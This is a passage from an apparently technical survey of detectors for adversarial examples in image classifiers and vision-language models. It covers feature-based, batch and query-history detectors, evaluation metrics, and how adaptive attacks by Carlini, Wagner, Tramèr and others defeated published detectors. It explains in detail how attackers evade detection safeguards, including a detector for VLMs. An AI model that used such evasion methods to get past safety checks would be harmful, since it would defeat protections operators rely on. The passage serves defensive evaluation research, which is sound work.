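Some trained detectors work from the image itself instead of the network's features. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that breaks each image down into patterns of different fineness and position, then applies a trained classifier to the result. The method relies on the conjecture that natural images have regular statistics, such as a dominance of smooth content, and that perturbations do not, because typical attacks don't control those statistics. An attacker who knew which patterns the detector used could control them, so the detector uses a secret key to select the patterns at random. This is in the spirit of Kerckhoffs' principle, since a defender can replace a leaked key, though only by retraining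 the detector.

A detector that reads a network's features depends on that particular network. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attached trained detectors to new classifiers without further training, and the detectors were right only 42.5% of the time. They then kept most of the old detector and trained small modules to translate the new network's features into the form the old detector was trained on, using the old network as a reference. Accuracy rose to 70.8%, compared with 66.5% for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. These tests used attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector.

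### Comparing features with the training data

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that measures how closely an input's features resemble those of clean training images, and rejects the input if it isn't similar enough to any class. The method needs no attacked images for training.

The defender first picks three layers of a trained network. For each layer, the defender trains a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to recognise the ten classes from that layer's features. Sotgiu and colleagues chose a version whose score for a class falls as an input moves away from that class's training examples. Each of the three machines gives ten scores, and a fourth machine combines the thirty scores into one final score per class, sₖ(x). The system then applies the rule

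answer with the highest-scoring class if maxₖ sₖ(x) > θ, and otherwise reject.

Sotgiu and colleagues set the threshold θ so that the system rejected 10% of clean images. Raising θ would make the system reject more attacked images, but also more clean ones.

Suppose the threshold θ is 0.4. An ordinary picture of a cat scores 0.9 for "cat", and the system accepts it. An attacker alters the picture just enough that the original network would classify it as "dog". Its features now lie in a sparse region between the two classes, where "dog" scores 0.3 and "cat" 0.2, so the system rejects it. If the attacker can make larger changes and pushes the features into the region where the features of dog pictures lie, "dog" might score 0.8, and the system accepts the wrong answer.

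In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the system rejected more attacked images as the budget grew from zero. At larger budgets, rejection stopped working because the images became indistinguishable from those of another class. The method therefore depends on attacked images having unusual representations in the network. Using three layers makes attacks harder, because even a small perturbation can make an image look typical of the wrong class at the last layer. In the tests, though, three layers did only slightly better than the last layer alone.

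Sotgiu and colleagues used an attack designed to avoid rejection, which was unusual at the time. Their scoring was more lenient than robust accuracy with detection because they counted every rejection under attack as a success, including rejections of images that the system would also have rejected when clean. Since the system rejected a tenth of clean images, this could raise the score by ten points or more.

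### Testing a batch of inputs

One image provides little evidence, so some detectors test a batch of recent inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistics to compare the features of a batch with those of a reference set of clean images.

The first, variance discrepancy, compares how widely the features spread. A similarity function gives each pair of images a value between 0 and 1, and the spread V is one minus the average similarity between different images in a set. The statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads:

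VD = (V_reference − V_batch)².

If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, then the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5, and VD is 0.01. The other statistic measures stability by comparing how the features in the two sets vary when random noise is added to each image several times. Attacked images tend to lie near a class boundary, so Zhou and colleagues expect these images to have less stable features. USAD combines both statistics into one number, with weights that account for the overlap between them.

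A permutation test sets the threshold. It pools the reference images with the batch, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. This is repeated many times, and the threshold is the value that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm is provably at most 5%.

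On CIFAR-10, with PGD at a budget of 4/255, USAD flagged essentially every batch of ten attacked images, while an earlier batch test that compares average features flagged 29%. Mixing in clean images makes the attack harder to detect. USAD flagged 90% of batches of 50 when 20 of the images were attacked and 35% when ten were. It flagged 3.8% of fully clean batches, in line with the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attack designed to fool the classifier while keeping the combined statistic small, and USAD still flagged 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of twenty.

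These are strong results, but an alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't show which images were attacked. Zhou and colleagues propose ranking the images by how much each adds to the statistic, but give no guarantee for the ranking. They also acknowledge that a harmless change in the inputs can raise an alarm. For instance, a new camera might change the spread of the features, and the 5% guarantee would then no longer apply.

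### Counting suspicious features in vision-language models

The same problem with changing inputs also affects a detector for vision-language models, which take a picture and text and answer in text. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which adds a sparse autoencoder to the model. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a long list, here 64 out of 32,768, and to reconstruct the values from them. The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, and trained the autoencoder on 500,000 attack-free examples.

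SAEgis uses the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack when 800 clean and 100 attacked images were run through the model. It counts how many of these features are active in each part of an image, averages the counts, and rejects the image if the average is too high. The best version also averages across three layers. The threshold is the value that 2% of a separate set of clean images exceed. That set had only 100 images, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest values.

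The table gives results for this version against FOA-Attack, a strong attack from 2025. NIPS17 and LLaVA contain everyday images, and the third set contains medical images. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The final column is calculated from the published precision, the share of rejected images that were attacked.

| Source of features and threshold | Test images | Attacked images rejected | Clean images rejected |
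|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | 100 | 1 |
| Medical | Medical | 92 | 5 |
| NIPS17 | Medical | 92 | 1 |
| Medical | LLaVA | 99 | 16 |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 100 | 22 |

The detector kept catching attacks when the type of image changed, but its false positive rate rose as high as 22%, eleven times the target. Everyday images activated more of the suspicious features than medical images did, so a threshold set on medical images was too low for everyday ones. The simpler method, which compares an image's raw features with the averages for clean and attacked images, rejected 78 of the 100 clean images in the last test.

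SAEgis also worked well against an unseen attack. With features chosen using an older attack, it caught 98 of 100 FOA-Attack images on NIPS17, though a version using only the last of the three layers caught 37. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

### Checking whether a prediction survives a transformation

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) run the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies, then compare the predictions. Slight blurring should not stop the classifier from recognising a cat in a clean image, but it may disrupt an attack that depends on exact pixel values. A large difference between the predictions is therefore a sign of an attack. Feature squeezing needs no access to the network's internal layers.

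The detector adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities between a picture and its simplified copy. Suppose a clean picture scores 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog", and its copy scores 0.86 and 0.14. The difference is 0.08. An attacked picture might score 0.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog", and its copy 0.7 and 0.3, a difference of 1.0. The defender uses clean images to set the threshold, aiming for about 5% false positives.

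Xu and colleagues simplified images in two ways, by reducing the number of shades each colour value can take and by smoothing out differences between neighbouring pixels. Reducing the shades suits MNIST particularly well because most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or nearly white. If only black and white are permitted, a black pixel that an attacker has raised to dark grey returns to black. In a photograph, many values lie close to the boundary between two permitted shades, so a small perturbation can push them into the next shade, which enlarges the change. This may partly explain why detection was better on digits.

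The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that different attacks call for different simplifications. The full detector therefore uses several and takes the largest difference. Across eleven attacks, it detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives.

All eleven attacks were static, meaning they were not designed to evade the detector. Feature squeezing relies on the wrong prediction changing when the input is simplified, but an attacker can keep altering the input after the classifier's answer has changed, until the wrong answer also survives simplification. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks were enough to get past the detector with little visible distortion.

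### Comparing successive queries

A black-box attacker often has to work by trial and error, changing an image slightly after each model output and resubmitting it. One adversarial example usually takes thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this similarity to detect black-box attacks in progress.

Blacklight rounds an image's pixel values coarsely, divides them into short runs, and computes a hash of each run. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any value in the run changes, and nobody can feasibly recover the run from it. Blacklight keeps a small selection of hashes as the image's fingerprint. Altering a few pixels affects only the runs that contain them, so two nearly identical images still share many hashes. Blacklight rejects a query that shares more than a threshold number of hashes with an earlier one. The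 defender sets the threshold high enough that unrelated images rarely exceed it.

The search covers queries from all users, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries across several accounts. Because storage is finite, however, Li and colleagues suggest clearing the stored fingerprints every day or two, which lets a patient attacker start again.

Li and colleagues evaluated Blacklight by its attack detection rate, the share of attacks it detects before they succeed, and its attack query coverage, the share of an attack's queries it recognises as part of an attack. Coverage matters because detecting an attack once may not stop it, since an attacker who loses one account can continue from another with everything learned so far. An earlier detector detected attacks but recognised fewer than 2% of their queries, and between 78% and 100% of persistent attacks still succeeded. Blacklight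 typically detected an attack within its first two to six queries and recognised over 90% of the queries for every type of attack except the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of a different class and took just under 40 queries to detect on average. When Blacklight rejected every query it recognised, no attack succeeded.

Blacklight works only if the attacker sends similar queries to the protected system. An attacker who knows the weights, or who has trained a substitute model, can do the whole search elsewhere and send only the finished image, so Blacklight has no similar earlier queries to match it against.

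Harmless users also send similar images. Consecutive frames from a security camera share most of their background, and Blacklight tends to mistake them for an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) address this with a two-phase detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. The first phase looks for similar queries much as Blacklight does, but adds randomness to the rounding to make the comparison harder to evade. For ImageNet, it compares 75 short runs of values and treats a query as similar to earlier ones if more than seven match. This low threshold causes many false alarms, which the second phase is meant to remove.

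Once a group contains at least 15 similar queries, the second phase tracks the probability the classifier assigns, across the sequence, to the class it predicted for the first query. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this probability should drift as the attack progresses, whereas for unrelated camera frames it should vary without a trend. The Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, checks whether values in the sequence depend on earlier ones, and the detector raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.025. In the experiments used to choose this threshold, the detector caught every attack sequence of 15 queries and flagged 2% of the harmless ones.

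Lee and colleagues then tested four kinds of query sequence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen to maximise its overall accuracy.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
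| Randomly chosen images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning removed Blacklight's false alarms but also more than half of its detections. The two-phase detector did not require this trade-off, though the test may somewhat overstate the detector's performance. Lee and colleagues also used camera stills to choose their thresholds, and the second phase assumes that a camera's successive scores are independent. If a car gradually drives into view, the scores could drift much as they do in an attack.

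In another test, they hid attack queries among thousands of harmless images and reported an average false positive rate of 0.06 on ImageNet, against 0.42 for default Blacklight. They first define this rate as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, but for this test they describe it as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. These two figures can differ greatly when attacks are rare.

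### False positives when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 80% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The detector rejects 80 attacks and about 50,000 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only about one in 626 rejected inputs is an attack.

On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, the same detector would reject 80 of every 100 attacked inputs and five of every 100 clean ones, so 94% of its rejections would be correct. Its precision would be higher only because attacks make up a larger share of the inputs. The precision figures for SAEgis and Metzen and colleagues' detectability figures also come from evenly mixed test sets.

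The next table keeps the catch rate at 80% and varies the false positive rate. In practice, a stricter threshold would also catch fewer attacks.

| False positive rate | Clean inputs rejected | Share of rejections that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1 in 1,251 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 626 |
| 2% | 19,998 | 1 in 251 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 13.5 |
| 0.008% | 80 | 1 in 2 |

The detectors described above mostly operate at false positive rates between 2% and 10%. For half of the rejections to be real attacks, the rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one clean input in 12,500. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of clean images, far more than the 100 used to set the threshold for SAEgis.

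How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejection only triggers a slower automatic check, 50,000 rejections per million inputs may be acceptable. If a person has to review each one, the 80 real attacks will be hard to find, and the reviewer may well stop taking the alarms seriously.

Detectors that examine several inputs together can do better if the attacks arrive together. USAD would divide the million inputs into 20,000 batches of 50 and, at its 5% level, raise up to about 1,000 false alarms. If the 100 attacks filled two batches, it would almost certainly flag both. If they were scattered one to a batch, it would rarely detect them, since it misses most batches in which a fifth of the images are attacked. Black-box searches are easier to detect because they send so many queries. Lee and colleagues report that one common attack needs 20,000 to 24,000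 queries against an undefended ImageNet model, so a single attacker could account for over 2% of a million inputs.

### What the area under the curve hides

Many papers on detection summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure is convenient because researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold.

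Each comparison is between one attacked input and one clean input, so the area under the ROC curve is the same whether attacks make up half of the traffic or one input in ten thousand. The area also gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, although few defenders would run a detector that rejected a tenth of clean inputs. The part of the curve below a 1% false positive rate can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

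Two detectors with the same area under the ROC curve can perform very differently at low false positive rates. Suppose one detector catches 80% of attacks with no false positives, and its catch rate rises linearly to 100% as its false positive rate rises to 100%. A second detector catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 10%, then catches everything. Both have an area of 0.9. In the million-input example, the first could stop 80 attacks without rejecting any clean inputs, while the second would have to reject about 100,000 clean inputs before it stopped any attacks.

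A detector can have a high area under the curve and still use a poor threshold. GraphRectify had an average area of 0.877, yet it got 29% of its decisions wrong at its fixed threshold of 0.5. A better threshold might have reduced the errors, but a defender would have to find it using clean inputs like those the system will receive. For deployment, it is more useful to report the share of attacks caught at a stated, low false positive rate, together with an estimate of how common attacks are.

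## Testing detectors against attackers who know about them

PGD searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and takes no account of any detector. An attacker who knows about the detector searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. In symbols, the attacker wants to

find x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≤ τ.

Here x is the original image, y is its label, d is the distance that defines the budget ε, f is the classifier, s is the detector's score, and τ is the threshold above which the system rejects an image.

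The detector adds the third condition, that the image must escape detection. This can only reduce the number of images the attacker can use, but the attacker needs just one. If a million altered versions of a picture fool the classifier, and the detector rejects 99.9% of them, a thousand remain. If PGD's results are typical of the million, the detector will catch about 99.9% of them in a test with PGD. An attack that searches for images meeting all three conditions could still find one of the remaining thousand, and if it did so for every picture, the catch rate would be zero.

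### Ten detectors at three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its weights, as in a white-box attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the kind of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its weights or the exact training data.

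The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and each attack aimed at a particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner measured the average Euclidean distance between the original images and the nearest adversarial examples they could find, rather than setting a limit on the distance. A useful detector should force an attacker who knows about it to make larger changes. The table gives results for five of the ten detectors.

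| Detector | Images | Attacks stopped when the attacker is unaware | Distance needed with full knowledge, relative to an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 1.1 times |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 98% | 1.1 times |
| Subnetwork that reads features (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 81%, at 28% false positives | 1.3 times |
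| Blurring the image before classifying it | MNIST | 80% | no increase |
| Variation in the output when parts of the network are switched off at random | MNIST | 75% | 1.8 times |
| The same | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 5 times |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported, even when the attacker was unaware of them. The inventors had mostly tested them on weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Metzen and colleagues' subnetwork, for instance, caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, while rejecting 28% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner found it hard to train, so a better-trained copy might have done somewhat better. A detector that chained together simple tests on successive layers would have rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. A statistical test that compares whole batches found no significant difference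 between clean and attacked images, even when it used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

With full knowledge of how each detector worked, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten that they tested. On CIFAR-10, people could not see the changes that any of the successful attacks made to the images. On MNIST, evading two of the detectors required much larger changes, which people might begin to notice.

The most resistant detector, shown in the last two rows, runs the network about 30 times with different parts switched off and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first white-box attack. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a loss function that was hard to optimise, changed it, and reached a 98% success rate. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported, in good faith, that the detector stops most informed attackers.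 Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising direction for later work.

Access to the detector did not matter much in the limited-knowledge tests, so defenders may gain little even if attackers are less likely to know the detector than the classifier, as Miller and colleagues believe. Metzen and colleagues had given a reason for that belief, which is that a system can keep the detector's output private. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the subnetwork on different halves of the training data and attacked one of them. Of the resulting images, 84% also fooled the other copy, and allowing changes 28% larger raised the share to 98%.

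Carlini and Wagner included zero-knowledge tests, in which the attacker is unaware of the detector, in their 2017 paper only to show that some detectors failed even these. They later regretted not making this explicit. Carlini and other colleagues discourage researchers from citing the paper as grounds for testing against unaware attackers, and call resistance to such attackers a bare minimum.

### Signatures that proved to be artefacts

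Several of the ten detectors relied on a property that adversarial examples were supposed to share. One such property came from principal component analysis, which describes each image as a combination of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial digits contained far more of the last patterns than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the difference and traced it to the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the last patterns consist mainly of those pixels. Typical attacks change them slightly because nothing penalises such changes, but an attacker can leave them alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame.

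Adversarial examples were also thought to have unusual features, far from those of the training images. This seemed to hold on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of their predicted class than the original images had. Any method that rejects images with unusual features, including the support vector machines that Sotgiu and colleagues later used, could therefore miss such examples.

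A third defence discarded the less important patterns, on the assumption that attacks depend on them. A small network that saw only the 25 most important patterns was nearly three times harder to attack than the same network with all 784. But an undefended convolutional network, the usual type for images, was more accurate and harder to attack than the small network with the defence.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody knew of any intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. The detectors had mostly learned patterns specific to particular attacks.

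### Thirteen defences in 2020

Better testing did not immediately produce better defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 owed their apparent robustness to masked gradients, and that adaptive attacks circumvented all seven. According to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all new defence papers included adaptive tests by 2020, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Still, none of the thirteen defences they re-tested was as robust as originally reported. The inventors of twelve of these defences replied and confirmed the findings.

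Eight of the thirteen defences had no detector. One of these replaced a standard component of the network with a deliberately jagged one. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 0.16% in the re-test. Another combined adversarial training with a step that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. It scored 32%, whereas adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40%. In both cases the added defence probably weakened the training, because the attacks used in training no longer found the most damaging changes.

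The other five defences could reject inputs. The table compares their original results with the re-test results. The image results are for CIFAR-10, and the re-tests in the first, second, fourth and fifth rows use a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | Original result | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether noise changes the class scores | 71.4% of attacks detected | none detected, and every attack fooled the classifier |
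| Rejects unusual class probabilities from a generative classifier | some accuracy left even at 25/255 | every attack succeeded |
| Checks whether half a recording gives half the transcript (speech) | some attacks failed even with no limit on the change | every attack succeeded, with changes about 12% larger than for an undefended system |
| One adversarially trained detector per class, beside an ordinary classifier | 30% robust accuracy | 11% |
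| The same detectors, also used to classify | 55% robust accuracy | 37% |
| Checks stability under noise and distance from a class boundary | apparently robust to an adaptive attack | 0% accuracy, none detected |

The noise test in the first row shows how a detector can work well against every existing attack and still fail against one designed to evade it. Some attacks stop just across the class boundary, where a little noise changes the answer back. Others, like PGD, go far beyond the boundary and make the classifier abnormally confident. The detector recognised both kinds. But an adversarial example can also lie at an ordinary distance from the boundary and receive ordinary confidence, and the re-test found such images within the budget. The original evaluation had included an adaptive attack, but that attack accounted only for the noise, so its images still had abnormal confidence.

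Detectors of this kind also fail for a more general reason. Most compute their score from values inside the network, so an altered image that produces nearly the same values as a genuine picture of another class will get nearly the same score. Tramèr and colleagues note that such images are much harder to make against an adversarially trained network, and leave open how well the noise test would work on one.

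In two of the papers, the published results contained signs of a problem. An attack on the speech detector sometimes failed even when the attacker could change the recording without limit, which should be impossible, because such an attacker can turn any recording into any other. In the paper in the last row, attacks using two loss functions that normally give results within a few percentage points of each other had success rates of 8.5% and 32%. Tramèr and colleagues checked the code because of this gap and found that its version of PGD lacked the sign function, so it took tiny steps whenever the classifier was confident.

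The per-class detectors are the exception. Tramèr and colleagues found little wrong with the original test and at first expected the defence to hold. The test's one flaw was that its attack wasted part of the budget trying to satisfy the detectors of all the wrong classes, when it needed to satisfy only one. A corrected attack reduced robust accuracy substantially but not to zero, and doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered it by only one more percentage point. The remaining robustness is therefore probably real. Even so, the better version's robust accuracy of 37% was below what ordinary adversarial training achieves without rejecting any inputs.

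Tramèr and colleagues conclude, as an informal rule, that for any given attack somebody can build a defence that stops it but is not robust. A detector that survives every published attack may do so only because it is the first of its kind. AutoAttack doesn't solve this problem, because it cannot directly handle the rejection step that many detectors have. Language-model agents can now automate part of this testing, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for this task, built from the papers and code of published defences.

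### Training the detector on attacks against itself

If a detector fails because it was trained only on attacks designed to fool the classifier, its designers can train it on attacks designed to fool the detector as well. This is adversarial training applied to the detector. The classifier is unchanged, so its own answers on clean images do not get worse.

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues retrained their detector subnetwork against an attacker who knew about it. During training, the attacker altered about half of the images in each batch, using the current gradients of both the classifier and the detector. The weight given to evading the detector rather than fooling the classifier varied at random from 0 to 100%. The original detector had fallen to near chance against such an attacker, but the retrained one stayed above 70% detectability at every weight tested.

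The retrained detector's score of 70% is a clear improvement, though not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The perturbation budget was also only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and the only informed attack in the test was the one used in training. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the retrained detector might leave fewer images that fool both networks, or might make such images harder for gradient-based attacks to find. Only the first would be real robustness, since the second is gradient masking, and we can't tell from their experiment which occurred. Carlini and Wagner attacked only the original version of the detector.

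Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, reported far stronger results with a method called RADAR. They trained six detector networks on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes of ImageNet. Against ordinary PGD, every detector had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. Against two adaptive attacks, the average was 0.13 or lower, which is worse than guessing because the detectors usually scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. Retraining the detectors on one of these attacks raised the averages to between 0.98 and 0.99. At a false positive rate of 5%, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from an average of at least 84% to 2% or less.

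These figures probably overstate the defence's robustness. Both adaptive attacks belong to the same family, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that work differently, and every test used a maximum-change budget. The reported robust accuracy of up to 99.9% also exceeds the best clean accuracy of any classifier in the paper, which was 95%. It must therefore be a more lenient measure than robust accuracy with detection, which requires the clean image to be classified correctly.

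A more serious problem is that detection improved as the budget grew. With smaller budgets, up to 17% of attacks succeeded against some detectors, but at the full budget of 16/255 hardly any did. Because a budget is a maximum, every image an attacker can reach with a small budget is also available with a larger one, so a competent attack cannot become less successful as the budget grows. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defences, lists falling success with a growing budget as a sign that the attack is flawed. The attack probably used the whole budget when a smaller change would have escaped detection.

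Lapid and colleagues also observe that, after retraining, the attacker's loss stops improving within a few steps and stays high. They take this as evidence of robustness, but the same pattern would appear if retraining had masked the detector's gradients. A gradient-free attack could distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a similar idea more carefully and got much more modest results. Their detector, called a verifier, is a second classifier that starts as a copy of the first. It learns to correctly label images altered to fool both networks. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too little probability to the first classifier's answer. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images.

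Each test used 1,000 images that had already fooled the classifier, and every attack targeted the detector under test. The table shows how many attacks got past the verifier and four simpler detectors that score inputs by confidence or features. The photographs of everyday objects and animals in STL-10 are larger than those in CIFAR-10.

| Images | Maximum change 8/255, verifier | Maximum change 8/255, simpler detectors | Euclidean distance 3.0, verifier |
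|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 98–100% | 96% |
| SVHN | 56–57% | 97–99% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 99.7–100% | 38% |

The verifier is clearly better than detectors without adaptive training, but more than half of the maximum-change attacks got past it. At the stricter false positive rate of 1%, it caught only about 22% of them on CIFAR-10. It did almost as well against two attacks it had not seen in training, but all the maximum-change tests ended in similar gradient searches, so this is weaker evidence that the verifier generalises than it seems.

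Differences in the relative size of the attack budget may explain much of the variation in the Euclidean results between datasets. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 lets the attacker go well beyond anything in the verifier's training. On STL-10, which has 27,648 values per image, the same change moves an image about 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 is comparatively tight.

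The tests may also make the verifier look somewhat stronger than it is, because each attack aimed at only one assigned wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues found that trying every wrong class and keeping the best result is usually more effective.

To their credit, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report which parts of their method work. Without adaptive training, 99.8% of attacks got past the verifier. The "signatures" of the title are patterns of internal activity that steer the training attacks towards images resembling the target class. They improved the verifier's clean accuracy but made detection slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, 57% of attacks got past the full method, compared with 51% for a verifier trained without signatures.

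The verifier system protects less well against attack than adversarial training of the classifier itself. Its first classifier labels about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the system rejects about 43% of successful attacks, so its robust accuracy with detection can be only around 40%. The user also gets no answer when the system rejects an attack. An adversarially trained network of the same type labels about 50% of attacked images correctly. The verifier system does keep more clean accuracy, at least 88% after false alarms compared with about 85% for the adversarially trained network, and its verifier learned from only half of the training images.

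### What a credible evaluation reports

An evaluation must begin with a claim that an experiment could refute, stating the distance metric, the perturbation budget, what the attacker knows and what the defender keeps secret. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker must not be able to work out the secret by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to every output fails this condition because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Drawing new random numbers for each input can meet it.

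The main results should come from attacks on the classifier and detector together, with evidence that these attacks were strong. An adaptive attack should do better than one that ignores the detector. Its success rate should not fall as the perturbation budget grows, and should reach 100% when the perturbation is unlimited. More steps and restarts should make little further difference. Several variants of PGD are likely to fail together, so at least one attack should work in a substantially different way from the others, preferably without gradients.

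*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct check. The researcher builds a modified version of the defence that is guaranteed to have adversarial examples within the budget, and runs the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Evaluations should also report robust accuracy with detection, so that readers can compare detectors with adversarially trained classifiers on the same scale. The tests should include datasets besides MNIST, since several detectors succeeded on MNIST because of properties of that dataset.

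Other researchers also need the code and the trained weights, because the people who break a defence are rarely its inventors. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they attacked, because those seven had no public code when the tests began.

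## The proof that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

A detector's published results can look doubtful before anyone has attacked it. Suppose one paper reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a maximum change of 4/255, and another reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. In 2022, researchers would have immediately doubted the classifier claim, because the best classifier trained without extra images scored about 79%. They would have found the detector claim more believable, because detection was widely thought to be the easier task. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two claims are equivalent if computing time is unlimited.

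### From a detector to a classifier

In this proof, "detector" means the whole system, a classifier that can also reject inputs. The theorem starts with a detector that gets a share α of clean inputs wrong, counting rejections as errors, and whose robust accuracy with detection is 1 − β at distance ε. It turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects, gets at most a share α of clean inputs wrong, and has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − β at distance ε/2.

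The new classifier runs the detector on the input x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that input. If there is no such input, the classifier guesses.

The construction can be illustrated with points on a line. Clean inputs of class A sit at 0 and those of class B at 10, and the detector accepts anything within 2 of either point and rejects the rest. With ε = 7.8, an attacker who starts at 0 can reach 7.8, but class B's accepted zone begins at 8. Every input within reach is therefore either labelled A or rejected, so the detector is robust.

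Suppose the attacker has half that budget, 3.9, against the new classifier. The attacker moves the input from 0 to 3.9, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 7.8. The only accepted inputs in that range lie between 0 and 2, and all of them are labelled A, so the classifier correctly returns A. With a larger budget, the attacker could have moved the input to 6.1. The classifier would then search from 2.2 to 10 and find only accepted inputs labelled B. The detector would correctly reject 6.1, but the classifier would wrongly return B, which is why the guarantee covers only half the distance.

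The general proof follows the same steps. Let x be a clean input on which the detector is robust up to ε, and let x̂ be an attacked version within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Whichever accepted input x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

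d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

x′ is therefore also in the region where the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct. The classifier can fail only on inputs where the detector fails, so its robust accuracy is at least as high as the detector's.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit five times, as 00000 or 11111. A receiver can detect up to four flipped copies, because any mixture of zeros and ones is invalid, but can correct only two, by taking the nearest valid message. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. A clean image corresponds to a valid message, and the attacker corresponds to the noise.

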